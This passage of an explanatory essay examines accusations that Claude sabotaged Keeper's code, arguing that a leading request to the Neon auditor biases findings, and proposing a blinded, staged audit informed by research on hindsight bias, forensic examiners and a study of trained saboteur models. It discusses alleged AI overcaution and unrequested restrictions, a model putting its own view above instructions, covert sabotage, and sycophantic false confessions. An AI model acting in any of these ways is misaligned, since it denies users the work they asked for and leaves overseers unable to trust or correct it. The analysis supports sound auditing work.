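Another possibility lies between overcaution and sabotage. Claude may have thought it wrong to match people by skin colour and knowingly put that view above its instructions, without wanting to harm Keeper. Kozloski's complaint about an "ideological rule" would then be largely correct, but whether this counts as sabotage would depend on the definition.

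### Asking an auditor to find sabotage

According to Freedom Bunker, Kozloski said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Another developer, known as Wappy, asked Neon to find where Claude had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense". Neon classed 142 of 413 changes by Claude (34%) as "security theater". That figure means little without the same check on changes made by people or other models.

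A third audit contains part of such a comparison. Youssof Al Toukhi, who develops mobile games, blamed Claude for writing 58 unwanted policies into his game. His own audit attributed about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to defaults that nobody had built yet.

Suppose Neon, when told to look for sabotage, reports it in 95% of projects that contain sabotage and 60% of projects that contain only ordinary mistakes. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so a report raises the probability of sabotage from 50% to only 61%. Suppose a neutral question lowers the two rates to 80% and 5%. Neon then misses more real sabotage, but the ratio is 16, so a report raises the probability from 50% to 94%. Kozloski could estimate the real rates by asking Neon both ways about projects whose history he already knows.

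The wording of Kozloski's request matters more for judging motives than for finding faults. The deleted preferences were in Keeper's code however he phrased it, and he might never have found them without asking. But a large project contains many odd decisions, and an auditor searching for sabotage has a reason to pick out the ones that look deliberate, as when someone checks many candidate causes against the same records. The auditor also has an obvious point at which to stop looking.

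Asking Claude about its own motives does not solve the problem. One user pressed it about Keeper until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," although it added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Breunig says models almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When they challenged correct answers from Claude 1.3, an early model, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Newer models may give in less often, but a confession is weak evidence if an innocent model would probably make one too.

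### What knowing the answer does to human judges

People have similar difficulties. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave 100 students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Twenty students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. He told another 20 that the British had won, and they gave it 57%. He told other groups that one of the other outcomes had happened, and they too thought that outcome more likely than the uninformed group did. In a second experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but the effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, remained.

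Knowing the outcome can mislead both sides in the Keeper dispute. Anyone who knows that the preferences vanished can easily read the words "protected trait" as the start of a plot. Critics can just as easily think that one line in a summary should have alerted Keeper's engineers.

In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested whether a suggestion can change how experts see physical evidence. Five experienced fingerprint examiners each received a pair of prints that he or she had judged a match about five years earlier. A colleague said it was the pair from a famous mistake, in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners were supposed to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now said that the prints did not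 match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original judgement.

Five people is a very small sample, and the experiment did not measure how often examiners change their minds without any suggestion. A follow-up by Dror and Charlton, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), included that comparison, with six examiners judging eight pairs each. They changed four of 24 judgements when they had misleading information, such as that the suspect had confessed, and two of 24 when they did not. So some of the reversals in the first experiment may have been ordinary inconsistency, although four out of five is a far higher rate than the follow-up found in either condition.

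Instructions can also narrow a search before anyone looks at the evidence. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight assumed that accidents result from chains of causes and hidden weaknesses, and they generally directed investigators to the same kinds of factor: people, technology, organisation and information. As the title suggests, the three expect investigators to find the causes their manual prepares them to find. But they studied the manuals, so their work doesn't measure how much an investigator's conclusions would change with a different one. Kozloski's request to Neon was narrower than any of these manuals because it named one kind of cause and one suspect.

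### Examining the evidence before hearing the suspicion

Forensic scientists have a remedy, which Dror and colleagues named linear sequential unmasking in 2015. An examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before she sees the suspect's print. She may then revise her description within limits, but she has to record what she changed. The order matters because an examiner who has just seen a clear print can think she sees the same features in a blurred one. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that FBI examiners had reasoned backwards in this way from Mayfield's print.

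Hiding information from an examiner has a drawback, because some of it may be relevant. A confession, for example, can make a suspect's guilt more likely. But if the confession influences her reading of the print, and a jury then adds the print to the confession, the jury counts the confession twice. Sequential unmasking withholds the information until she has read the print, so that others can see what the print contributed by itself. Like preregistration, it leaves a record of what someone thought before learning more.

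The method needs some changes for code. A reviewer should see Claude's instructions from the start, because she can't tell whether Claude broke one without knowing what it was. She can review the code without knowing the accusation or the author's name.

### A better audit of Keeper's code

An auditor could begin by collecting changes that Claude, other companies' models and Keeper's engineers made on similar tasks. She would remove the names and rewrite all the comments in one style, because reviewers may recognise a model by how it writes. She would also plant some deliberate sabotage and honest mistakes to measure how often the reviewers confuse the two.

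The reviewers should include people as well as models from several companies. They would work in stages and record their answers, with a level of confidence, before moving on:

1. They see the code and the original instructions, and list every departure from the instructions.
2. They see the messages that went with the code, and note which departures the author disclosed.
3. They read the author's written reasoning, where it exists, and judge whether each undisclosed departure was a mistake.
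4. They guess who wrote each change, then learn the answer and the accusation.

If they guess the authors much better than chance, the auditor has not hidden the authors' identities well enough. Otherwise, she can compare the results with what each explanation implies.

| Explanation | What reviewers should find |
|---|---|
| Ordinary error or too much initiative | Other models depart from instructions about as often as Claude |
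| Overcaution | Claude departs more often, mainly by adding restrictions, and makes little effort to hide them |
| Limits on AI research skills | Claude does worse on some AI research tasks, but not on other work |
| Sabotage | Claude damages the work and conceals it, even when its agents know what they have done |

In an Anthropic study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and included two harmless models for comparison. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Including harmless models was a good idea, but two are too few to show that false alarms are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The experiment also did not include saboteurs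 that try to hide, and Claude's accusers believe they are dealing with one.

Old records are also limited because Keeper may have given Claude harder tasks than it gave other models, so a higher rate of mistakes might not be Claude's fault. If Keeper can restore its project to 20 October, the auditor could give several models the same instruction many times each, then repeat the test with "hair length" in place of "skin tone". If Opus 5.5 drops skin tone far more often than hair length, and other models drop neither, the problem lies in how Claude treats sensitive traits.

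The artist Astropulse tried a comparison of this kind. He posted that an image model Claude had helped him build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean pictures after 4,000. But Arbus said that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude", so Neon may have had Claude's work to learn from. For a fair comparison, Astropulse would need to start Claude and Neon from the same files with the same instructions, and run each more than once.
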